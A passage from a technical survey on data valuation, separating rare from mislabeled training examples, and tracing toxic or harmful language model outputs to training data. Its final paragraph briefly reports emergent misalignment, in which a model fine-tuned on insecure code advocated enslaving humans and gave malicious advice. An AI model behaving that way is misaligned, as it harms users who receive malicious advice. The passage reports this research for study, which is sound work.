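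Ghorbani and Zou found a similar effect in a face dataset in which only 21% of the images showed women. They calculated values for a gender classifier using validation images balanced by sex and skin color. Every training image with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable 20% showed women. Removing the images with negative values and weighting the rest by value raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%. The values helped correct the imbalance, but they did not identify wrong labels.

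High values can also mislead. The four highest-valued toy points are the rare one and the three near 0. A classifier trained on them gets 4 of 6 test points right (67%), because none of them is near 10. Training on four points chosen at random gives an average accuracy of 80%. Training on the two highest-valued points from each recorded class gives 100%.

Bai and Zhi report the same pattern on real images. They used nearest-neighbor Shapley values to choose ten CIFAR-10 images to train on. The ten highest-valued images covered 5.3 of the ten classes on average and gave 43.3% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for ten random images. Taking the highest-valued image from each class gave 68.2%.

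They also tested whether covering more kinds of image is enough when the data contains errors. They turned 30% of a pool of CIFAR-100 images into outliers with random labels, then chose 100 images from the pool. Choosing for variety alone filled at least 97% of the selection with corrupted images, and accuracy fell to about 1%. When they first discarded the less typical half of the pool and then chose for variety, accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 15.6% for random images. The typicality filter worked because the corrupted images were outliers. Rare examples are also atypical, so the filter could remove them too.

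*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) gives a formula for how redundancy weakens selection when extra examples never hurt and add less as the dataset grows. The strength of these diminishing returns, c, ranges from 0, when an example adds the same amount to every subset, to 1, when an example may add nothing once the others are present. The k highest-valued examples give at least (1 − c)² times the best performance possible with k examples. This guarantee falls to 25% at c = 0.5 and to zero at c = 1. It is a worst-case bound, so selection may do much better in practice.

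Splitting a group's worth also matters when the values determine payments. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a seller who exactly copies another supplier's data earns money for the copies and reduces the original supplier's share. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes valuing data in the order people produced it, which gives exact copies no value.

### Two worlds with the same values

Ghorbani and Zou's experiments suggest that Shapley values are good for choosing which data to keep, but later studies often found them no better than random selection. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a theorem about the utility function, which assigns a performance score to every subset of the data.

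Suppose someone knows all the Shapley values and must decide which of two subsets, A or B, gives the better model. Any rule is allowed, including one that involves chance. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of answering correctly over all utility functions for which A is at least as good as B, and let q be the same for all those for which B is better. Wang and colleagues prove that

p + q ≤ 1

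Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so without assumptions about the utility function, no rule based on Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing. This is because a utility function for n examples consists of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each nonempty subset, and the Shapley values reduce these to n, so many different utility functions give the same values.

Their smallest example has three suppliers and a validation set drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each supplier has data from a different source. In the other, suppliers 1 and 2 each have data from the same two sources, and supplier 3 has data from the third.

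| Suppliers whose data the model trains on | Accuracy, different sources | Accuracy, overlapping sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

With different sources, each supplier adds 1/3 in every order. With overlapping sources, supplier 1 adds 2/3 if it comes before supplier 2 and nothing if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the six possible orders, so supplier 1's value is 1/3. Supplier 2 has the same value by symmetry, and supplier 3 always adds 1/3.

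All three suppliers have a value of 1/3 whether or not the data from suppliers 1 and 2 overlaps. A buyer who can afford two suppliers should avoid that pair if their data overlaps, but can choose any pair if it doesn't. The values don't show which case applies. Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values, which weight the subsets differently, so switching to either one doesn't solve the problem.

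### When selection works, and how a mistake gets credit

Wang and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose a dataset contains k clean examples and some bad ones, and swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers performance:

V(S with bad example) ≤ V(S with clean example), for every subset S that contains neither

Then the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best possible subset of size k. The difference between a clean example's value and a bad one's is a weighted average of the differences in this condition, so no bad example can have a higher value than a clean one. The set of all clean examples is the best subset of size k because replacing the bad examples in any other set of that size with clean ones, one at a time, never makes it worse.

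Their experiments agree with both theorems. With logistic regression on clean data, Shapley selection did only slightly better or somewhat worse than random selection. When many labels were wrong, it came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. They measured performance on the same validation set they had used to calculate the values, which favors the method.

The toy dataset violates this condition. A classifier trained on only the points at 0 and 0.1 gets three of the six test points right. Adding the clean point at 0.2 leaves accuracy at 3/6, whereas adding the mislabeled point at 0.35 raises it to 4/6. The wrong label causes an error at 0.34, but the mislabeled point is the only example of class 1, so the classifier now gets the test points at 10.05 and 10.15 right.

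Selection still works in this case. Keeping the seven highest-valued points removes only the mislabeled one and gives an accuracy of 6/6. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a mistake can get credit in some subsets and still have the lowest average.

A repeated mistake can have a positive Shapley value. If the dataset contains a second copy of the mislabeled point, each copy has a value of +0.031, although deleting both would still raise accuracy from 5/6 to 6/6. The two copies share the loss from the error at 0.34, so each loses only 0.05, while each still gains 0.081 from the test points of class 1. Removing every example with a negative value can therefore leave systematic mistakes in the dataset.

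Some mislabeled images in Tang and colleagues' X-ray data received high Shapley values. All of the 100 most valuable images were labeled "pneumonia", and 22 of them were mislabeled. Each of the 22 showed some abnormality, such as an opaque area or a mass. True cases were scarce in the training data, while half of the validation images were labeled "pneumonia", so an abnormal lung with the wrong diagnosis still helped the model. Tang and colleagues add that a better image representation or a more complex classifier might have distinguished pneumonia from the other abnormalities. The high values may therefore partly reflect the limits of the model they used.

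Tian, Fan and colleagues argue in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) that the negative theorem need not apply in practice, because real data and models do not produce arbitrary utility functions. They trace the failures to averaging over the whole validation set, which can give two training examples the same value even though they help with different validation examples.

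They assume that, for any single validation example, a training example that helps in some subsets never harms in others, and they report that violations are rare. Under this assumption, they prove that the sum of a subset's Shapley values gives useful information about whether the model will classify that validation example correctly.

Averaging these separate values would give the ordinary Shapley value. Tian and colleagues instead combine them so that further help with a validation example counts for less when the selected data already supports it well. They report substantially better selection across a range of datasets and models. The separate values also give information about mistakes that is lost in the average. The mislabeled toy point has a value of −0.75 for the test point at 0.34 and small positive or zero values for the others, but its average is only −0.027.

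### Finding errors and improving the model

Ranking errors low is useful for cleaning data, but correcting those errors may barely improve the model. Zhang and colleagues separate the two goals in a study of Banzhaf values for nearest-neighbor classifiers. The Banzhaf value is the average gain from adding an example, with equal weight on every subset of the other examples:

Banzhaf value of i = (1/2^(n−1)) × sum over all subsets S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

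Most subsets contain about half of the examples, so medium-sized subsets dominate the average that gives the Banzhaf value. This is the same as fixing t at 1/2 in Beta Shapley's procedure. Very small subsets count for less than in the Shapley value, and the mislabeled toy point has a Banzhaf value of −0.105 instead of −0.027. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) also proves that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value gives the ranking most robust to noise in the measured performances. Scores that put heavy weight on a few subsets are more sensitive to errors in those subsets.

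Hard-label valuation measures performance on a test point as 1 if the neighbors' vote is correct and 0 otherwise. Soft-label valuation uses the share of votes for the correct label instead. If one of five neighbors is mislabeled and the other four are right, the soft-label score drops from 1 to 0.8, while the hard-label score stays at 1. Soft-label valuation therefore exposes a mislabeled example that disagrees with its neighbors, even if that example never changes a prediction.

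Zhang and colleagues flipped 5% of the training labels in 12 datasets and checked which scores ranked these examples lowest. Soft-label Shapley values and influence functions did best overall. On CIFAR-10, their F1 scores were 0.48 and 0.39, compared with 0.09 for hard-label Banzhaf values. Hard-label Shapley values reached only 0.18, so most of the gap comes from the performance measure rather than the Banzhaf weights.

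The researchers then flipped the labels of the lowest-valued examples and measured accuracy. Many of the first examples chosen by soft-label Shapley values were planted errors, but flipping them often didn't change accuracy. Accuracy rose considerably when hard-label Banzhaf values were used instead, although the examples they chose were not necessarily planted errors. If an expert's time is expensive, it may be poorly spent on checking mistakes that never affect a prediction.

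However, this experiment changed labels without anyone checking them. When the lowest-valued example was already labeled correctly, flipping its label made it wrong, and some of the gain in accuracy may have come from such flips. An expert would leave those labels alone, so cleaning the data by hand could improve accuracy less.

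## Methods that separate hard examples from wrong ones

If a score rises both when an input is unusual and when its label is wrong, the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. Researchers have therefore looked for a second measurement that differs between rare and mislabeled examples. Some train the network further and record which examples it forgets, while others compare several networks or track how predictions fluctuate during training. Another approach is to add data whose labels are trusted.

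*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) shows that most error detectors follow the same procedure. The developer trains a model, takes a measurement for each example, often repeats this over several models or stages of training, and combines the results into one trust score. According to the survey, an exception is probably wrong if it lies in a region of the data with many examples, nearly all of which share a label. The procedure stops working in regions with only a few examples whose labels disagree, because the data alone cannot show whether one label is wrong, a class boundary runs through the region, or both classes really occur there. A detector can decide such cases only by adding an assumption.

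The most direct method is to add a separate estimate of how unusual the input is. Some detectors in the survey adjust a label-error score by this estimate, and one computes both numbers and then clusters the examples. D'souza and colleagues instead train on altered copies of each example, which gives rare examples artificial neighbors. The model's confidence on rare examples then rises, while its confidence on examples whose labels the input cannot explain stays about the same. Other detectors choose trusted examples separately within each class, so that examples from a small class aren't compared with those from a large one. This protects a class the developer already knows is small, but not an unrecorded rare group inside a large class.

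### Forgetting during further training

Maini and colleagues divide the training data at random into two halves. They train a network on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training on the second half alone while checking its predictions on the first half. An example's second-split forgetting time is the first epoch after which the network never again predicts the recorded label. They also record a learning time, the epoch in the first stage after which the network always predicts that label.

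If a dog photograph is labeled "cat", the second half contains many similar photographs with the correct label, and training on them moves the network's prediction for the mislabeled photograph back toward "dog". A rare example has few or no similar examples there, so the network's prediction for it changes only slowly. Complex examples have many similar examples with the same correct label, and the network continues to classify them correctly.

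A linear model illustrates the mechanism. Each input is the sum of a direction shared by its group and some noise of its own, and both parts contribute to the output. A mislabeled example might have recorded label −1 in a group whose true label is +1. After the first stage, the group direction might contribute +2 and the example's own noise −3, giving an output of −1, which matches the wrong label. Training on examples from the same group in the second half then raises the group's contribution. Once it passes +3, the output turns positive and the model has forgotten the wrong label. A rare example's output of +1 lasts longer, because no example in the second half lies along its group's direction.

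Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for groups with perpendicular directions, in a space with far more dimensions than examples. They assume that the learning rate is small and that the first half contains one mislabeled example and one rare example, while the second half contains neither kind. With high probability, training can then be stopped at a point where the model predicts the mislabeled example's true class and still classifies the rare example correctly.

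Their other theorem is a warning about training for too long. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, the parameters after t steps of the second stage are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the separator with the widest margin for the second half, and ρ(t) stays bounded. Anything the model retains from the first half is in ρ(t), which matters less and less as log t grows. In the limit the model forgets the rare example too, because ŵ contains almost no information about its group. Only the complex examples remain safe from being forgotten. The proof doesn't show when to stop training a real network.

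The table gives the AUCs of several measures for ranking mislabeled images above correctly labeled ones, after Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels at random.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Learning time | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Number of epochs classified correctly, first stage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence in the recorded label, first stage | 0.95 | 0.86 |
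| Second-split forgetting time | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.96 | 0.93 |

On CIFAR-10, second-split forgetting reached 0.94, while three measures from ordinary training ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. A fourth, the network's confidence in the recorded label over the whole first stage, did slightly better than second-split forgetting and needs no second stage. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network classified an image correctly also beat second-split forgetting. The evidence for the extra training is the combination in the last row, which did best on both datasets.

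A separate test of group size used a dataset of 20 classes, each made up of five groups with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. The network learned the smaller groups much later, but group size had almost no effect on when it forgot them. Even the smallest groups had about 16 images in each half, so the test did not cover examples that are alone in their group.

Some correctly labeled images are also forgotten early. A network trained to tell horses from airplanes first forgot images that included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky. It had learned to use the background as a shortcut, and training on the second half of the data reinforced this. An airplane on grass conflicts with the shortcut much as a wrong label would, but it could teach the network to look at the airplane. For such images, the assumption that training on the second half doesn't make the network forget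 rare examples is false.

The method also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, a large network learns the new half without forgetting the old one, and if it is very high, the network forgets nearly everything. At rates similar to those in the first stage, forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between random seeds and 0.63 between architectures. One run scores only half of the data, so a developer has to swap the halves and train again to score the rest.

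### Disagreement between models

*Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* uses several small networks in place of a second stage. Each network trains briefly on the same noisy data and ranks all the examples by loss. Dividing the rank by the number of examples gives a value from just above 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A mislabeled example contradicts the broad patterns that every network learns first, so its value should be near 1 in all of them. An example near a class boundary may have a high value in one network and a low value in another, because small differences in training shift the boundary.

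The first of the paper's two scores is the variance of an example's ranks. An example with ranks of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 has a variance of about 0.00007, while one with ranks of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 has a variance of 0.062. A developer who keeps the examples with the highest variance discards the first and keeps the second. The developer also discards an easy example with ranks of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, which has the same low variance as the first.

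The other score uses only the mean rank:

score = mean rank × (1 − mean rank)

The mean-rank score is highest for examples of medium difficulty. It equals the variance of the ranks plus a term that grows as individual ranks move away from 0 and 1. The two scores treat an error differently when one network fits it. Ranks of 1, 1 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.056, above the main experiment's cutoff of about 0.02, so the variance rule would keep this example. Its mean-rank score is 0.14, well below the cutoff of about 0.24, so the mean-rank rule would remove it. The mean-rank rule would also narrowly remove the boundary example with ranks of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, which scores 0.232.

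Using ranks instead of raw losses is essential, because an example's loss can vary a great deal between networks while its rank stays the same. For instance, an example could have losses of 8, 10 and 12 in three networks and still be the hardest example for all three. Horváth and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong and kept the quarter of images whose losses varied most. Of the labels they kept, 53% were wrong, compared with 7% when they chose the images whose ranks varied most.

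The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with errors planted in 10% or 25% of the labels. There, the mean-rank rule beat random pruning by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points and the variance rule by 1.7 to 9.4. The table compares both rules, and the rule that keeps the easiest images, with random pruning under different kinds of error. The researchers kept a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images and half of the Food-101 images, which are food photographs with ambiguous labels.

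| Dataset and errors | Mean-rank rule | Variance rule | Easiest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none added | −1.4 | −0.4 | −7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% random | +5.3 | +4.1 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% on hard images | +11.3 | +7.2 | +5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 9% human | +3.2 | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human | +4.5 | +9.1 | +14.6 |
| Food-101, none added | −1.3 | +0.2 | −4.9 |

Both rules do only slightly worse on clean data, and on clean CIFAR-100 they even beat random pruning. On Food-101, neither gains much, but they avoid most of the damage from keeping only one end of the ranking. When 40% of the labels are human errors, the order of the three rules reverses because so many images are mislabeled that the errors spread into the middle of the ranking, where these rules select examples.

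The networks must also stop training before they memorize the errors. With eight networks and 25% wrong labels, 3.4% of the labels in the kept quarter were wrong when the variance was measured at epoch 10, and 20.9% were wrong when it was measured at epoch 30.

Neither rule can protect a rare example that every network finds hard. If all of an example's ranks are in the hardest 5%, their variance is at most 0.05² ÷ 4, or about 0.0006, whether the label is right or wrong. Both rules would therefore remove the only photograph of a bird species along with the errors. The accuracy gains don't rule this out, because they are averages over the whole test set. Losing a group that makes up 1% of the test images lowers the average by at most one point, which a gain of 11 points would hide.

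Horváth and colleagues also tried using the variance without removing any examples. Examples with low variance appear less often during training but get more weight when they do. At the extreme, an example appears about an eleventh as often as usual with eleven times the weight, so its expected effect on each update is unchanged. With 25% errors on hard images, the network fit 15% of the wrong labels instead of 94%, and accuracy rose from 74.9% to 84.5%. On clean data, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The researchers suggest that the scheme works because a network needs repeated exposure to memorize a wrong label. A rare example keeps its total weight, but if the network can learn its correct label only by memorizing it, the network may need the same repeated exposure.

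### Fluctuation early in training

A single network can supply a second measurement if the developer tracks its predictions over time. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, call their score DUAL. They follow the probability that the network gives to the recorded label over windows of ten epochs. Let m be the mean of that probability in a window and d its standard deviation. Then

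DUAL = average over all windows of (1 − m) × d

The first factor measures difficulty and the second measures uncertainty. An easy example with m = 0.95 and d = 0.02 scores 0.001 in a window. A mislabeled example that the network has not begun to fit, with m = 0.02 and d = 0.01, scores about 0.01. A hard example that the network is partway through learning, with m = 0.4 and d = 0.2, scores 0.12. Cho and colleagues keep the highest-scoring examples, so they discard both the easy example and the mislabeled one.

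This works only if, at the moment of scoring, the network has started to learn the useful hard examples but not the errors. Cho and colleagues stop after 30 of the 200 epochs in a full training run on clean CIFAR data, and after 50 when they add label noise to CIFAR-100. A rare example that the network would start to learn only at epoch 80 looks just like an error at epoch 50.

With 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images randomly mislabeled, a network trained on all the data reached 65.3% accuracy. Removing the 30% of images with the lowest DUAL scores raised accuracy to 75.4%, whereas removing a random 30% lowered it to 61.8%. Removing the lowest-scoring half left only 116 of the 10,000 mislabeled images.

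Most of this gain comes from the uncertainty factor. An older score, Dyn-Unc, uses only the fluctuation and averages it over the full training run. It gave 74.1% after removing 30% of the images, and both Dyn-Unc and DUAL gave 73.4% after removing half. DUAL's main advantage is that it needs much less training.

On clean CIFAR-100, removing 30% of the images with DUAL lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 77.4%. Removing 90% lowered it to 34.4%, compared with 45.1% when training on a random tenth of the data, so with pruning this heavy DUAL has the same weakness as other difficulty scores. Cho and colleagues then sampled images at random instead of keeping the highest-scoring ones, with probabilities that favor easier images as more data is removed. This raised accuracy at 90% removal to 54.5%.

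In another experiment, the researchers damaged some of the images with blur, fog, low resolution, random noise or a covered rectangle, but kept their correct labels. DUAL removed more of the damaged images than the other methods did, and test accuracy was higher as a result. A low DUAL score therefore means that the network has either already learned an image or not begun to learn it, and a wrong label is only one reason it may not have begun.

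### Comparison with a trusted model

RHO-LOSS, which Mindermann and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares two losses on the same example:

score = loss under the model in training − loss under a reference model

The reference model trains on separate data with clean labels. A high score means the model in training gets the example wrong but the reference model can predict its label, so the example is worth learning now. The losses in the table are invented to show how the subtraction treats different cases.

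| Training example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant and already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Mislabeled | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Rare, with similar examples in the reference data | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Rare, with no similar examples there | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Mislabeled, with the same error in the reference data | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

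RHO-LOSS scores the examples in the first four rows as a developer would want. In the last two, it scores the rare example about the same as an ordinary error and gives the repeated error the highest score. It therefore has the same two weaknesses as signed influence, which depends on a validation set that covers the rare groups and does not repeat the mistakes.

Horváth and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, with a reference network trained on 5,000 held-out images. They used the score to decide how often each example appeared, and compensated with weights as in their own method. This did worse than ordinary training in every setting, including clean data, and results varied enormously between runs. With 25% errors on hard images, average accuracy was at most 31%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training. They attribute this to the sampler concentrating on a few high-scoring examples,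 which the network then memorized. The original method, RHO-LOSS, picks the top scorers from a large random batch and uses no weights, so this result doesn't show that it would fail too.

Trusted data can also strengthen second-split forgetting. Maini and colleagues trained a network first on 50,000 synthetic images and then on real CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the synthetic images that the network forgot soonest raised accuracy on real test photographs by up to 10% when the images came from an older type of generator. With a newer generator, whose images were closer to the real ones, the gain was under 2%.

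### Repairing labels instead of deleting examples

Deleting a mislabeled image discards an image that is still usable. Relabeling methods keep the image and try to correct its label during training. They show the network several altered versions of each image and penalize it when its predictions for them differ. If the altered versions of a mislabeled dog image look like those of correctly labeled dog images, the penalty moves the network's prediction for the mislabeled image toward "dog".

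Park, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduce Prune4ReL in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*. The method chooses a small training subset that makes it as likely as possible that wrong labels will be corrected. To do this, it measures how much support each image has from similar images in the subset.

1. Train a network briefly. For each image, record its internal representation and the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class.
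2. Set the support of every image to zero.
3. Add to the subset the image with the largest gain, tanh(support + confidence) − tanh(support).
4. Raise the support of every sufficiently similar image by the similarity times the confidence of the new member. Repeat from step 3 until the subset is full.

The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so extra support adds little once an image already has plenty. An image with no support and a confidence of 0.9 has a gain of 0.72. Once that image is in the subset, a near-copy with the same confidence has a support of about 0.9 and a gain of only 0.23. An isolated image with a confidence of 0.5 has a gain of 0.46, so the method picks it before the near-copy. This favors rare examples over redundant ones, unlike most methods that favor confident predictions. The choice doesn't depend on the recorded label, because the confidence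 is for whichever class the network predicts.

Park and colleagues prove that this step-by-step choice achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. They also prove that the relabeling model's error has an upper limit that falls as total support rises, provided similar images rarely belong to different classes.

The researchers tested Prune4ReL on human labels for CIFAR-10, about 18% of which were wrong, and kept a fifth of the images. Between 17% and 19% of the labels in the subset were wrong under each of three selection methods. Training corrected 90.3% of the wrong labels when Prune4ReL chose the subset, 75.2% when the researchers chose images to be as spread out as possible, and 61.7% when they chose the images the model forgot most often. Which images are in the subset can therefore matter as much as the share of wrong labels.

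About 40% of the human labels used for CIFAR-100 were wrong. Training on a fifth of the images, chosen by a class-balanced version of Prune4ReL, gave 52.9% accuracy. Choosing the fifth with the lowest loss, the best of the other methods, gave 48.5%, and a random fifth gave 46.5%. With four fifths of the images, Prune4ReL was only 0.1 points ahead of the lowest-loss method.

Most of the improvement comes from relabeling. When human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ordinary training on a random four fifths of the data gave 67.5% accuracy. Training with a relabeling method on a random subset of the same size gave 91.8%, and choosing the subset with Prune4ReL added another 1.1 points.

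Repair and deletion pose different risks to rare examples. If the closest matches to a photograph of an unusual bird are all photographs of airplanes, the penalty could push its prediction toward "airplane" even though its label is correct. The 90.3% figure counts successful repairs of wrong labels and leaves out any correct labels that training overrode.

### Random and systematic errors

Most of the experiments above use label errors added at random. George and colleagues consider errors that depend on the input more realistic and harder to handle. They assembled 19 datasets of text and tables that had been labeled by automatic rules. A rule might, for example, mark a message as spam if it contains a certain phrase. Between 3% and 50% of the labels are wrong, and errors are most common where the rules fit the data poorly or contradict one another.

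Loss separates mislabeled examples from hard ones better when the label errors are random than when they are consistent. Suppose 30 of 100 nearly identical images in a ten-class dataset have wrong labels. If the errors are random, each wrong class gets about three of the labels. A model that has learned these proportions gives each wrong label a probability of about 0.03 and a loss of 3.4, while the correct label has a loss of 0.36. If all 30 wrong labels are the same class, the model gives that class a probability of 0.3 and a loss of only 1.2, so the errors look like moderately hard examples.

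When 60 labels are wrong, random errors still leave the true class as the most common label, with 40 images against about seven for each of the others. Systematic errors make the wrong class the majority, so further training on a second half with the same mistakes would make the network forget the correct labels. The correct labels would also be the hardest to fit across the small networks, and relabeling would replace them with the wrong class.

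Horváth and colleagues tested pruning on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of label error, each affecting 40% of the images. In one test, they changed the labels of the hardest images to random wrong classes. In the other, they used labels containing human errors. Both kinds of error tend to fall on hard images, but people also repeat the same confusions between classes. When a quarter of the images were kept, the mean-rank rule beat random pruning by 14.9 points with the artificial errors and by 4.5 points with the human ones. The share of wrong labels in the kept quarter was 19% with the artificial errors and 34% with the human ones. Keeping the easiest images gave about 77% accuracy in both tests and was the best pruning rule for the human errors.

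Their sampling method did better, reaching 76.1% accuracy after training on the labels with 40% human errors, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. But ordinary training reached 77.0% at its best epoch, before it had memorized most of the errors. The researchers found that epoch by looking at the test set, so 77.0% is an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve. A developer with a small, trustworthy validation set could still try early stopping first, since it needs no scores.

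Relabeling has the best results on human errors so far, with accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 even when 40% of the labels are wrong. Park and colleagues also mislabeled 20% of ImageNet, with each wrong class depending on the true one. When they kept 40% of the images, Prune4ReL reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for a random subset. The gains for DUAL and the AUCs for second-split forgetting come only from tests with random errors, so it is unknown how much of either would remain with systematic errors.

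A detector that finds more errors may also remove the only examples of a particular kind. George and colleagues therefore judge detectors by the share of errors they find, how evenly the classes are represented after filtering, and the test loss of a model trained on the remaining data.

Systematic errors share a cause, which is a practical advantage. An expert who traces one mistake to a labeling rule can correct every label that rule assigned, including those with ordinary scores.

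## Tracing bad behavior in language models to training examples

When a language model produces a harmful response, a developer may want to know which training examples made that response likely. Many training data attribution methods answer this with the influence function and a new target. Earlier sections measured influence on correct validation examples. Here the target is the harmful response itself. If g_bad is the gradient of the loss on that response, then

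score of i = g_badᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

A positive score means that giving example i more weight would make the harmful response more probable, so the developer looks for the examples with the highest scores.

A high score is still ambiguous, because a training example can raise the probability of a response by teaching anything the response contains, including fluent English, a list format or the topic. The loss on a response is the sum of the losses on its tokens (words or pieces of words), and most tokens in a long harmful response are harmless. Suppose 190 harmless tokens each add a gradient of length 1 in a direction for fluent English, and 10 harmful tokens each add a gradient of length 5 in a direction for harm. The totals are 190 for English and 50 for harm, so with H set to the identity, a training example that teaches only English scores higher than an equally strong one that teaches only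 harm.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, found this dilution in long responses, so they used confirmed unsafe training examples as the target instead of the model's own responses. To find these examples, a moderation classifier, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, flagged fewer than 200 candidates in the training data, and people checked them. In one test, the researchers hid 97 unsafe conversations among about 41,700 others. Their method detected planted conversations up to 7.5% better than existing detectors, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. For short outputs that showed gender bias, the model's own outputs worked as the target.

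Other researchers compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines the activations at the end of the prompt with the gradient that shows how the activations at the start of the response should change. Of the 100 examples this method ranked highest for Llama-2-7B, 99.6% were planted harmful ones, compared with 42.5% for LESS, a gradient similarity method, and 5.6% for influence functions. However, the researchers had added a separately curated harmful set to a general instruction dataset, so a method could partly succeed by recognizing the source or format.

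### Toxic text: from documents to tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary influence functions on toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text. To compute the scores, they used the average gradient over many toxic completions from a public benchmark as the target. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch.

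Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered toxicity by 33%, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21% and reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13%. Many of the high-scoring documents contained common tokens such as punctuation and "the", which occur in all kinds of text, including toxic completions.

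The researchers changed the method in four steps, which together make up IF-Guide:

1. Subtract influence on harmless text. They compute a second average gradient from non-toxic completions, and use the difference between the two gradients as the target.
2. Score tokens instead of documents. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its score splits exactly into one score per token.
3. Select a small set of tokens. They call a token toxic if its score is in the top 1%, and rank documents by how many such tokens they contain and how high those tokens score. Starting with the top document, they select the toxic tokens and the token on either side of each, and stop at 2% of all tokens.
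4. Penalize the selected tokens during training.

For token j of document i, with loss gradient g_ij, the score is

token score = (g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_ij

Suppose the word "the" has an influence of 0.50 on toxic text and 0.48 on harmless text, while an insult has influences of 0.30 and 0.01. Ordinary influence ranks "the" first. Subtracting the influence on harmless text from the influence on toxic text gives "the" a score of 0.02 and the insult a score of 0.29.

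The new training loss, with p as the probability that the model gives to each token, is

loss = −(sum of log p over the other tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over the selected tokens)

Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1, which exactly reverses the usual gradient for a selected token. Training then makes that token less probable in its context. The token stays in the document, so the model can still use it to predict the words that follow.

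The table compares IF-Guide with other methods on Pythia-160M. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 completions, and a classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The second column shows the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reward-augmented decoding steers the model's choice of words as it generates text, so the researchers did not report its perplexity.

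| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.557 | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 0.413 | 39.0% | 25.63 |
| Remove documents the classifier flags | 0.339 | 30.4% | 25.63 |
| DPO | 0.348 | 33.0% | 26.47 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.118 | 9.4% | – |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 5.4% | 26.77 |

Removing the documents that a classifier flagged cut toxicity by 39% without worsening perplexity. Removing half the data based on ordinary influence scores cut it by less, so filtering by content worked better for toxic text. IF-Guide cut toxicity by 82%, but it also trained the model against the selected tokens, while both filters only removed documents. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better scores.

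The same classifier also selected the toxic completions for the target and graded the results, which could favor IF-Guide. With a different classifier that detects stereotypes and other implicit toxicity, the average highest score for a one-billion-parameter model fell from 0.548 to 0.245, a smaller but still large drop.

Larger models lost more fluency. Perplexity rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data. When they applied IF-Guide while fine-tuning pretrained models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

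### Replacing a response with a direction

Emergent misalignment is harder to trace than toxicity because the training data and the bad behavior may have few words in common. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code.

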